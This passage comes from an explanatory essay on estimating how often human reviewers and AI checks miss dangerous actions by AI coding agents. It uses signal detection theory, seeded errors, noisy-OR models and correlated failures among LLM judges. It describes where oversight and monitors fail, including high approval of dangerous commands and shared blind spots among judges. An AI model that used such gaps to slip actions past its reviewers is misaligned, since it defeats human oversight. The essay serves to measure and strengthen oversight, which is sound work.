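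A modeller should not assume that explanations lower the miss rate. Stein cites a randomised study in which a biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it explained its output. The difference between these two reductions was not statistically significant. Accurate AI raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points. With effects of this size, AI assistance would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about a fifth of cases came with biased output, so average accuracy can rise even when clinicians miss many of the AI's errors.

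### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory can measure a reviewer's ability to spot problems separately from their willingness to object. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the theory's basic form, which goes back to a 1966 book by Green and Swets.

Signal detection theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be treated as a number. The impressions from sound actions and those from problems form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread, and the reviewer objects whenever an impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′. If d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell problems from sound actions.

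Two observed rates are enough to calculate both quantities. The hit rate is the share of problems the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound actions the reviewer blocks. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The threshold c is zero for a reviewer with no leaning either way and positive for one who tends to approve.

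The invented reviewer misses 30.2% of problems. If the reviewer also blocks 2% of sound actions, d′ is 2.6 and c is 0.77. If the reviewer then lowered the threshold until they blocked 10% of sound actions, the miss rate would fall to about 10% with no change in d′. Among 10,000 actions with 100 problems, the lower threshold would prevent about 20 misses and add about 790 false alarms.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. The best threshold can be stated as a likelihood ratio β, which is how many times more probable an impression must be for a problem than for a sound action before the reviewer objects:

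β = [P(sound) / P(problem)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Rarer problems justify a higher threshold for flagging. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person who sees an automated verdict should also use a lower threshold after an alarm and a higher one when there is none. A model of such a reviewer needs an arrow from the automated verdict to the miss, with a separate miss probability for each verdict.

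In the model of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who take advice from an AI system more accurate than themselves do better overall if they tend to accept it. This tendency also leads them to follow more of the system's wrong advice.

Screen design can also move the threshold without changing accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that measures of accuracy and agreement do not reveal such shifts. It also reports that people using hypothesis-driven systems, which help them weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, kept thresholds similar to those of people without AI.

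For the invented reviewer, inadequate evidence would mainly lower d′, while over-trust would mainly raise the threshold for blocking an action. More warnings about the agent's errors might correct over-trust, but if the reviewer can't see a file name, the warnings would only lead the reviewer to block more actions, whether harmful or not.

### What an approval rate can establish

An approval rate is not a miss rate, as the earlier examples showed, but it does set a lower limit on misses, because a reviewer cannot stop more problems than the number of actions they reject. If r is the share of actions rejected and q the share that contain a problem,

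miss rate ≥ 1 − r / q

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If 10% of prompts contained a problem, users would be missing at least 70% of them. If 3% or fewer did, any miss rate would be possible. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than 3%, so the 97% approval rate gives almost no information about how often users miss them.

Including the result with planted commands makes it possible to estimate sensitivity. If users block about 3% of sound prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones, d′ is 0.8 and c is 1.5, which means they distinguish the two poorly and lean strongly towards approval. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would still approve 35% of dangerous prompts and would block 35% of sound ones. The estimate is rough because it combines data from ordinary users and paid testers.

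Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they give plans more thought, but a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else. The rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how many problems users catch here either.

Approval rates also leave out actions that never reach a reviewer, so the model needs a separate variable for them. For example, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

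### Measuring misses with seeded errors

When a company plants problems among the real ones in a reviewer's daily work, the share of these seeded errors that the reviewer approves directly estimates P(miss | problem). Approved seeded errors must not be able to do damage. The vendor in the Claude Code experiment changed only the text on the testers' screens, so the dangerous command never ran when a tester approved it.

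The company could instead audit approved actions after the fact. If 1% of the agent's actions contain a problem and the reviewer misses 30.2% of those, 1,000 approved actions contain about three misses. An auditor would have to investigate all 1,000 to find them. If the company plants 100 problems, the reviewer misses about 30, and the company already knows where each one is.

Seeds may be easier or harder to spot than real problems. The dangerous commands in the Claude Code experiment were meant to be obvious, so people might miss subtle ones even more often. If seeds and real problems differ in a known way in their mix of types, a company can correct for this by measuring the miss rate for each type and weighting it by how common that type is in practice. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of obvious seeds and 60% of subtle ones. With equal numbers of each, the measured miss rate is 35%, but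 if 80% of real problems are subtle, the corrected estimate is 50%. This correction does not help with types that nobody thought to plant.

The types should also be separated by severity. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reviews written by a language model helped expert developers find more of the minor issues in code but not more of the serious ones. A single miss rate for all seeds would have fallen, even though the developers missed serious problems as often as before.

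Comparing reactions to seeded and natural errors is a more direct test. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that sometimes inserts small bugs into AI-written code. It records how students responded to inserted and naturally occurring bugs in 2,636 sessions. The inserted bugs came with feedback, so the responses don't show how often people miss bugs in unaided review. A company could make the same comparison without the feedback, using problems discovered later as the natural errors.

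Natural errors can give very different results from seeded ones. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of comparable notes and the reviewers introduced no errors, about 12% of the notes with such errors still had them after review. Errors were common in those notes, and the reviewers' task was to correct a draft. Neither was true in the Claude Code experiment.

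Information shown with a seed can also affect the result. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) randomly labelled pieces of code as the work of a junior or a very senior programmer, and as written with or without AI. The seniority label biased reviewers' judgements, but the AI label did not. Seeds should therefore carry the same labels as real work. Three of the four code samples contained planted bugs. Clean samples like the fourth let researchers measure false alarms and calculate d′.

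Reviewers may also know or suspect that someone is testing them. The Claude Code testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured. Knowing this could have made them more careful than usual, but having nothing of their own to lose could have made them less careful, so the direction of the error is unclear. In a workplace, reviewers who recognise seeds can pass every test and still miss real problems. New seeds based on past incidents are harder to recognise than a fixed set.

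Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Stein reports that pilots depend less on automation after training that exposes them to deliberate failures, and that warnings alone work less well. Regular seeding might have a similar effect on reviewers. The measured miss rate would then apply only while the company keeps planting problems, and it would be too low for a team that never sees planted problems. Planting many problems also makes problems more common, which can itself change the miss rate.

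The invented company can combine its seeded errors with the experts' earlier estimates. When over-trust is the only listed cause present, the experts' best estimate of the miss rate was 33.5%, and their 80% range for the link probability corresponds to miss rates of about 14% to 57%. A beta distribution with parameters 2.3 and 4.7 roughly matches this estimate and range. The parameters sum to 7, so the experts' judgement counts for as much as seven test problems.

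Suppose the reviewer misses 33 of the 100 seeds that arrive under those conditions. The updated miss rate is

(2.3 + 33) / (7 + 100) = 0.33

With a leak of 5%, the link probability for over-trust is still about 0.30, but its 80% range narrows from 0.10–0.55 to roughly 0.23–0.36. If the reviewer treats seeded problems like real ones, there is now well under a 1% chance that the link probability is below 0.16, where over-trust would stop being the best single cause to eliminate.

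## When causes of failure affect one another

When over-trust is the only listed cause present, planted problems measure its effect alone. The results don't show how often a reviewer fails when also overloaded. High workload and over-trust may occur together more often than by chance, and together they may cause failure more often than the noisy-OR formula predicts.

Modellers often confuse correlation between causes with interaction, though either can happen without the other. Causes are correlated when they tend to occur together, which changes the share of cases in each row of the reviewer's table. Causes interact when their combination is worse than the formula predicts, which changes a row's miss probability.

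Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, use one term both for factors that occur together and for factors that amplify each other's effects. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, interviewed eight specialists in human reliability methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the specialists thought that the factors in their methods are interdependent, and Baweja and colleagues take this as a reason why a multiplicative formula might be appropriate. That follows only if the factors amplify each other's effects, not if they merely occur together.

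### Causes that occur together

The miss rate falls slightly, from 30.2% to 29.4%, in the case mentioned earlier, where high workload always brings over-trust and both stay as common as before. Both are then present in 30% of cases instead of 15%, over-trust alone in 20%, and neither in 50%. Inadequate evidence remains independent of both. The probability that the reviewer stops a problem is

0.95 × 0.92 × (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.706

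The miss rate falls because the triggers overlap more. The workload trigger still fires in 6% of cases and the over-trust trigger in 15%, but both now fire in 1.8% of cases instead of 0.9%. When two triggers fire on the same problem, the result is still only one miss. The same holds for any two events:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Positive correlation increases the last term and leaves the other two alone.

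The average understates the change because the miss rate rises from 40.6% to 51.1% under high workload but falls from 25.7% to 20.1% under normal workload. If the company compared busy and quiet hours without recording over-trust, it would calculate a link probability of 0.39 for workload instead of 0.20. Park and colleagues warn of similar double counting in nuclear plants, where a complex task also raises workload and an analyst may penalise the operator for both.

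The company needs to know why high workload and over-trust are correlated before it can choose between keeping workload normal and always providing adequate evidence. If high workload causes over-trust, keeping workload normal also reduces over-trust, and the miss rate drops to 20.1%. If understaffing causes both, keeping workload normal alone leaves over-trust at 50% and the miss rate at 25.7%. Always providing adequate evidence would give a miss rate of 23.2% in either case, so it is the better remedy only if understaffing is the cause.

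Some research suggests that high workload can lead to over-trust. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well an automated aid performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it. This is a conjecture, since the study's participants had only one task. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sought help from automation more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. The review *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* states that overload, complexity and fatigue worsen complacency about automation.

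Other lapses may not follow trust so closely. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment with 16 volunteers in which mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The paper had predicted that more reliable automation would make people complacent and let their minds wander.

Incident reports are a risky source for such correlations. Park and colleagues describe a study by Boring that found correlated factors, including available time, stress and complexity, in 82 US incident reports. Park and colleagues assume that looking only at events affects the strength of a correlation but not its existence. That assumption fails in the invented example, where workload and over-trust are independent in the original table but have a correlation of about −0.14 among misses because of explaining away.

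### Causes that are worse in combination

*Counterfactual diagnosis* says that interactions between causes will probably violate the noisy-OR's multiplication rule for diseases, but assumes the rule is a good approximation.

The rule could plausibly fail badly when a reviewer is both overloaded and trusting, because that reviewer may not read even the riskiest commands. A trusting reviewer with plenty of time may still read a command and notice something odd, and an overloaded reviewer who distrusts the agent may still read the riskiest ones.

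Suppose that, with adequate evidence, high workload and over-trust together make the reviewer miss 90% of problems instead of 46.8%. The other seven rows of the table stay the same. The overall miss rate then depends on how often the two causes coincide:

| How the causes occur | Noisy-OR | Pair misses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30.2% | 35.4% |
| Workload always brings over-trust | 29.4% | 39.7% |

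Interaction alone adds 5.2 percentage points and correlation alone subtracts 0.8, but together they add 9.6. The 90% row covers 12% of cases when the causes are independent and 24% when workload always comes with over-trust, so the correlation doubles the effect of the interaction.

Whether correlation raises or lowers the miss rate depends on the size of the interaction. Correlation turns one case with only high workload and one with only over-trust into one case with both and one with neither. Writing m for the miss probability in each row and δ for the increase in the share of cases with both causes:

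change in miss rate = δ × (m_both + m_neither − m_workload − m_over-trust)

With adequate evidence, the change is zero when m_both is 24.0% + 33.5% − 5.0% = 52.5%, the same figure that the additive rule of IDHEAS gave earlier. If m_both is higher, correlation raises the overall miss rate.

To detect an interaction, the company needs planted problems that arrive when both causes are present and the evidence is adequate. Out of 25 such problems, the noisy-OR predicts about 12 misses, while the interaction in the example produces 22 or 23. If the company treats 18 or more misses as a sign of interaction, it has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and would almost never overlook an interaction this large. Only 12% of cases meet these conditions, so the company needs to plant about 210 problems to get 25 that do.

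### Evidence from monitoring tasks

One simulator study allows a direct comparison with the formula. In *Simulator-based Human Reliability Analysis using Bayesian Network*, Nizar, Miwa and Uchida tested 16 people who supervised a ship's engine, eight with high expertise and eight with low. The task was either easy (on the open ocean) or complex (entering port). Participants did each version once while it was unfamiliar and again later. The researchers froze the simulation and asked questions to measure how well participants understood the situation.

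Among the experts, the share with low comprehension was:

| Task | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 13% |
| Complex | 25% | 63% |

A noisy-OR based on the two single effects predicts about 34% for a complex and unfamiliar task. With eight people, the difference is only between three and five of them. The individual scores in the same paper also seem to put two experts rather than one in the low group for the easy unfamiliar task, which would raise the prediction to 44%.

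Those scores, which are values of the sensitivity d′, suggest how an apparent interaction can arise. Unfamiliarity lowered the experts' average d′ by about 1.0 on the easy task and 0.9 on the complex one, so unfamiliarity and complexity did not amplify each other on that scale. But together they pushed most people below the cut-off for low comprehension.

The same could happen to the invented reviewer. Suppose high workload lowers d′ and over-trust raises the threshold for objecting, each by enough to produce the miss rate it causes alone. If the two shifts add up, the reviewer misses 70% of problems when both causes are present, compared with 46.8% under the noisy-OR. Causes can therefore interact, in the noisy-OR's sense, without any special mechanism.

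A modeller's formula can also remove an interaction that is present in the data. Nizar and colleagues set the network's probabilities with a formula based on weights from four experts, rather than using their measured shares directly, and adjusted it to fit the simulator results as a whole. For experts on the complex, unfamiliar task, the network has a 25% probability of low comprehension, although the share in the simulator was 63%.

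The ferry experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion, since complexity and a missing warning together caused more misses under time pressure than a noisy-OR predicts. Neither experiment varied trust, so the 90% in the example is still an assumption.

Human reliability analysts have not settled the question either. IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's tool for applying IDHEAS, uses the noisy-OR formula without a leak for three basic factors: available information, task complexity and familiarity with the scenario. Two of these are the conditions that Nizar and colleagues varied. Baweja and colleagues found more support for adding effects than for multiplying them in the few papers that compare formulas, and found that developers often chose a formula by convention. They recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time.

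In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth looks for "error contexts", combinations of conditions that raise the probability of error beyond their separate effects. She identifies them through factor analysis, which groups conditions that vary together. These groups can suggest where to look for an interaction, but conditions can also vary together without interacting.

### When the error is large

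Comparisons between noisy-OR networks and networks with full tables have usually found only small differences in performance. Woudenberg and van der Gaag investigated why in *Using the noisy-OR model can be harmful ... but it often is not* (2011) and extended the analysis in *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* (2015).

According to Kaemingk, who compares her own results with theirs, a wrong entry for two causes together can greatly change the predicted effect only if both causes are likely to be present. The arithmetic is simple:

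error in the overall rate = share of cases in the row × error in the row's miss probability

In the example, the row is wrong by 43.2 percentage points but covers only 12% of cases, so the overall rate is wrong by 5.2 points. If the pair occurred in fewer than 4.6% of cases with adequate evidence, the overall error would be below two points. For a given error in the row, the size of the leak doesn't affect the overall error. Adding more causes makes a large error less likely, because a row then covers many cases only if each cause in it is very common.

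That protection disappears when the company already knows that the causes are present. With the causes otherwise independent, the noisy-OR underestimates the miss rate by the following amounts:

| What the company knows | Share of cases in the 90% row | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 5 points |
| Workload is high | 40% | 17 points |
| Workload is high, over-trust is present | 80% | 35 points |
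| As above, and the evidence is adequate | 100% | 43 points |

A noisy-OR can therefore give a tolerable annual average but a poor forecast for a busy shift. It can also mislead an investigator. After a miss, it gives a 25% probability that high workload and over-trust were both present, but the correct figure, which accounts for their interaction, is 36%.

Woudenberg and van der Gaag conclude that practical reasons alone sometimes justify using the noisy-OR even when its assumptions are false. They also show that careless use can produce badly calibrated probabilities, which do not match how often the events occur. For the company, the noisy-OR is safest where the two causes rarely occur together and nobody uses the network to decide what to do when both are present.

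### Protective conditions

Training should make misses rarer, but in a noisy-OR a cause can only make them more common. One way around this is to list "untrained" as a cause, but training then helps least on shifts with the most other causes present. If the link probability for "untrained" is 0.10, training lowers the miss rate from 14.5% to 5% when no other cause is present, but only from 71.3% to 68.1% when all three others are.

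The DeMorgan gate of Maaskant and Druzdzel treats protection separately. Harmful causes combine as in a noisy-OR, and each protective condition then prevents a fixed share of the misses that would result:

P(miss) = noisy-OR probability × ∏ (1 − protection), with the product taken over the protective conditions present

If training prevents 30% of misses, it lowers the miss rate from 5% to 3.5% when no listed cause is present and from 68.1% to 47.7% when all three are, so it now helps most when all three are present. In the experiment, 25 students supplied the numbers for a DeMorgan gate faster than for a full table, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the results were not statistically significant.

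Some protections work against one particular cause. For example, Park and colleagues cite SPAR-H guidance that experienced operators tolerate stress better. An equivalent for the invented reviewer would be training that halves the link probability for high workload but does not change the one for over-trust. Neither formula above can represent this, but separate link probabilities for trained and untrained reviewers can.

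### Repairing the model

To model correlation, the company has to change the part of the network that describes the causes. It can draw an arrow from workload to over-trust or add a common parent with arrows to both. Suppose 40% of problems arrive on understaffed shifts. On those shifts, workload is high in 60% of cases and over-trust is present in 80%. On other shifts, the figures are 10% and 30%. The overall frequencies are still 30% and 50%, but the two causes now occur together in 21% of cases instead of 15%. The miss rate is 29.9% under the noisy-OR and 37.1% with the interaction.

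The common parent also lets the company evaluate a remedy that affects both causes, which a model with unrelated causes cannot represent. If understaffing makes both causes more common, full staffing on every shift would cut the miss rate from 37.1% to 23.1%.

When causes interact, the model's miss probabilities have to change. The simplest fix is to merge workload and over-trust into one variable with four states: neither, workload only, over-trust only and both. Each state gets its own measured miss probability, and the merged variable then combines with inadequate evidence through the ordinary noisy-OR. The model then needs five numbers instead of four.

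The merged variable also raises the miss rate when all three causes are present from 68.1% to 94%. The original figure made inadequate evidence look helpful, because the miss rate is 90% when the other two causes are present and the evidence is adequate. The overall miss rate becomes 36.1% if the causes are independent and 41.3% if workload always brings over-trust.

When several pairs interact and share causes, merging them soon leads back to a full table. Lemmer and Gossink (2004), in *Recursive noisy OR*, proposed a rule that keeps any combination the modeller knows and calculates the rest from smaller combinations. Let s be the probability that the reviewer stops a problem, after division by 0.95 to remove the leak, and let E, W and T stand for inadequate evidence, high workload and over-trust. For three causes, the rule is

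s(EWT) = s(EW) × s(ET) × s(WT) / [s(E) × s(W) × s(T)]

The known miss rate of 90% makes s(WT) equal to 0.10 / 0.95, or 0.105. The other values still come from the noisy-OR, so

s(EWT) = 0.48 × 0.42 × 0.105 / (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.063

Restoring the leak gives a miss probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.063 = 94%, the same as with the merged variable. If the company later measures another pair, it can enter that value without redesigning the network.

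The rule works when two causes together are more likely to produce a failure than the noisy-OR predicts, and when they are less likely to than it predicts but still more likely to than either cause alone. If one cause cancels another, the rule can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. In *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*, Anand and Downs found this problem in children's medical records and used the ordinary noisy-OR wherever it occurred.

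The networks were trained on 11,000 records and tested on 5,187 others. Each network's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen child with asthma above a randomly chosen child without it. The recursive rule scored 0.724, the plain noisy-OR 0.697, and a network with a table learned directly from the data 0.726. In a second set of about 2,000 records, the scores were 0.629, 0.612 and 0.637, respectively. The difference between the recursive rule and the plain noisy-OR was not statistically significant in either set. The score does not measure calibration, so a network that models oversight could score well and still underestimate how often an overloaded, trusting reviewer misses a problem.

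## When several checks fail together

The invented reviewer misses 30.2% of problems. If the company finds that rate too high, it can add a second check, such as another reviewer or an automatic filter on the agent's actions. The benefit depends on how many problems the new check misses and on whether they are the same ones the reviewer misses.

### The product rule

As noted earlier, a problem gets past several checks only if they all miss it. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose misses are independent,

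P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂

The premise of independence means that the second check does as well on the problems the first one missed as it does on all the others. Without it, the formula needs another term:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies this formula to an AI system that writes code and another that tests it. The paper measures dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the product of the two separate failure rates. A ratio above 1 means the two systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

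In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) multiplies the miss rates of separate checks, which assumes that their misses are independent. The paper responds to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that such a model can still be a useful backup. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 40%, the two together miss 20% × 40% = 8%.

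The case for independence is that a language model doesn't get tired, which is a good argument as far as fatigue is concerned. Suppose the researcher misses 20% of hazards by day and 50% at night, while the AI always misses 30%. Together they miss 6% by day and 15% at night. If day and night hazards are equally common, the average is 10.5%, which is also the product of their average miss rates, 35% and 30%. Fatigue creates no covariance here because only the researcher's miss rate changes.

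Other conditions, such as a missing label on a bottle, can mislead both the researcher and the AI. Miss rates of 20% and 40% could produce any joint miss rate from 0% to 20%, and Radpour does not measure the correlation that would narrow this range. The paper cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This result would fit the product rule only if the AI alone missed about 55% of cases, and Radpour does not give the AI's own miss rate.

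The 8% also holds only if the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the researcher dismisses half of them, the joint rate rises to 20% × (40% + 30%) = 14%. Radpour acknowledges this problem and calls uncritically deferring to wrong AI output the most dangerous case.

### Two invented reviewers

Suppose the company hires a second reviewer with the same link and leak probabilities as the first, and either can block any action. The joint miss rate depends on what they share:

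| What the reviewers share | Both miss | Second misses, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 30% |
| The three listed causes | 12.6% | 42% |
| The listed causes and the cause behind the leak | 15.4% | 51% |
| Everything, so they always fail together | 30.2% | 100% |

Two reviewers who share the listed causes have the same screen, busy hours and degree of trust in the agent, so they are always in the same row of the eight-row table. Within a row their misses are independent, so the probability that both miss is the square of that row's miss probability. Averaging the eight squares, weighted by each row's share of cases, gives 12.6%. This exceeds 9.1% because a row with a high miss probability affects both reviewers at once.

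The leak can be shared too. If a misleading file name deceives one reviewer, it may well deceive the other. Suppose the leak trigger always fires for both or for neither. It fires in 5% of cases, and in the other 95% only the listed causes can produce a miss. Averaging the squares without the leak gives 10.9%, so

P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.109 = 0.154

The shared leak matters most when none of the listed causes is present. Each reviewer then misses 5% of problems. Two reviewers with independent leaks would miss the same problem 0.25% of the time, but two with a shared leak do so 5% of the time, twenty times as often.

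With a shared leak, the rate at which all reviewers miss a problem cannot fall below 5%, however many reviewers the company hires. Five independent reviewers would all miss only 0.25% of problems.

Correlation between causes within each person can lower each reviewer's miss rate but raise the chance that both reviewers miss the same error. For example, if high workload always brings over-trust, each reviewer's miss rate falls slightly to 29.4%, as shown earlier, but the joint rate with a shared leak rises from 15.4% to 16.1%. Uncertainty about the reviewers' common miss rate would further raise the company's estimate of joint failure.

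### Putting a number on dependence

The company may not know which causes its checks share. THERP, the method from nuclear plants described earlier, offers five levels of dependence for this situation. The analyst picks a level by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one. If k is the second check's miss rate without any dependence, and a is the degree of dependence,

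P(second misses | first missed) = a + (1 − a) × k

| Level | a | Second misses, given that the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 30% | 9% |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

The table uses a miss rate of 30% for each check. THERP's creators chose the values of a without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

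A company can estimate a by planting the same problems in front of both reviewers. If the first misses w of them and both miss m,

a = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

With 1,000 planted problems, the invented reviewers who share everything except their luck with the listed causes would give w = 302 and m = 154. This makes a about 0.30, which is between moderate and high dependence. When two checks have equal miss rates, a is also the correlation between their misses.

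Yang and Park applied their formula to students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, above THERP's moderate level in every pair. These estimates are uncertain because each is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Yang and Park also took their baseline error rate, k = 0.001, from another method, although the students made far more errors than that. In one pair, the second action failed in 53% of the trials in which the first had failed, which gives a dependence of 53%. But students failed that second action in about a third of trials overall, and using that rate as the baseline lowers the dependence to about 30%.

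Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, point out that THERP's levels do not consistently cover the range of possible dependence, which can also be negative. For example, a reviewer who hears that a colleague has been careless may look harder, which could make the joint miss rate lower than the product rule predicts.

The beta-factor model takes a different approach. Engineers use it for sets of identical machines, such as backup pumps. It divides the failures of each machine into those that happen separately and those from a common event that defeats all the machines at once. The share of failures due to common events is β. For two reviewers with miss rate Q and a common event of probability c = βQ,

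P(both miss) = c + (Q − c)² / (1 − c)

The shared leak is an event of this kind. It has a probability of 5%, so β is 17%, and the formula gives a joint miss rate of 11.7%. This is below the correct 15.4% because the formula leaves out the listed causes that the reviewers share. A β of 38% would reproduce the 15.4%, but it would give 12.3% for the rate at which three reviewers all miss the same problem, when the correct figure is 9.7%. A single β cannot represent a cause like high workload, which makes every reviewer more likely to miss a problem without making any of them certain to.

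A copula, which joins separate distributions, can represent gradual dependence. In the most common type, the Gaussian copula, each reviewer has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and misses the problem if the score is above a threshold. The threshold sets the reviewer's miss rate, and the correlation between the two reviewers' scores sets the dependence. A correlation of 0.47 reproduces the joint miss rate of 15.4%.

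Modellers can reuse that correlation with different miss rates, but the result may be wrong. When no listed cause is present and each reviewer misses 5%, the copula gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, while the shared leak gives 5%. Other copulas link extreme scores more closely. To choose between them, modellers need data on rare joint failures, which few companies have.

The Fréchet bounds require no assumption about dependence:

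max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For the two reviewers, the joint rate must lie between 0% and 30.2%. If the company is confident that the dependence is not negative, the lower bound rises to 9.1%. The range is so wide that the company can't promise a joint rate of, say, 10% based on miss rates alone. The lower bound is more informative for weak checks. The paid testers in the Claude Code experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. Two checks with that miss rate would both miss the same command at least 72.8% of the time, even if their misses overlapped as little as possible.

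### Programs written independently

Organisations often try to make checks independent by separating the people who do them. Software engineers tested this idea in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more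 programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Some checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, but tested for only one of the two possible values, zero and 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that common mistakes are the ones most likely to survive testing.

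Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covers only one small program. It rejects the assumption that versions fail independently, but does not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

A replication with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 programs for the same specification, written by five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 pairs in different languages for which a correlation could be calculated, 81 failed on identical inputs. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle through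 three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one especially bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and voting is well suited to overruling a single outlier. Voting did little against the shared error. The worst 5% of single programs each had at least 429 failures per million, and the worst 5% of voting groups each had at least 419.

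Experiments can reveal dependence between checks more easily than they can rule it out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failure rates have to be extremely low. By the rule of three, a company would need to plant 30,000 problems without a single joint miss to show that two checks jointly miss fewer than one in 10,000.

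### Shared errors among AI models

A company may prefer AI tools for additional checks because they are cheap and don't get tired. But if it adds several, they may make errors on the same cases. Researchers have measured this mainly for language models used as judges, which grade answers or classify texts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Each had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The paper converts the average correlation between errors, φ, into an effective number of independent judges:

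effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

The formula describes how much information a vote contains. It does not give the probability that every judge is wrong, so a modeller should not use 2.2 as an exponent in the product rule. That would give 8.6% here, compared with the observed 5.1%.

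Items that are hard for everyone could explain such clusters of errors. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with finer groups. But disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model, and on disputed items a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading of the sentence.

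*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found the same pattern on three related datasets. All 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively, when the expected number would again be far below one if their errors were independent. The paper notes that differences in difficulty between items could produce this even if the models shared no flaw.

Varying the models or prompts does not make checks independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Two models that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from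 the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing two weak filters with two strong ones may therefore lower each filter's miss rate while making the remaining misses overlap more.

All of these measurements compare AI models with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that a person and an AI model will share fewer errors than two AI models do, because people and AI models learn in different ways, but it treats this as a hypothesis to test for each human-AI pair.

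### Layered techniques for AI safety

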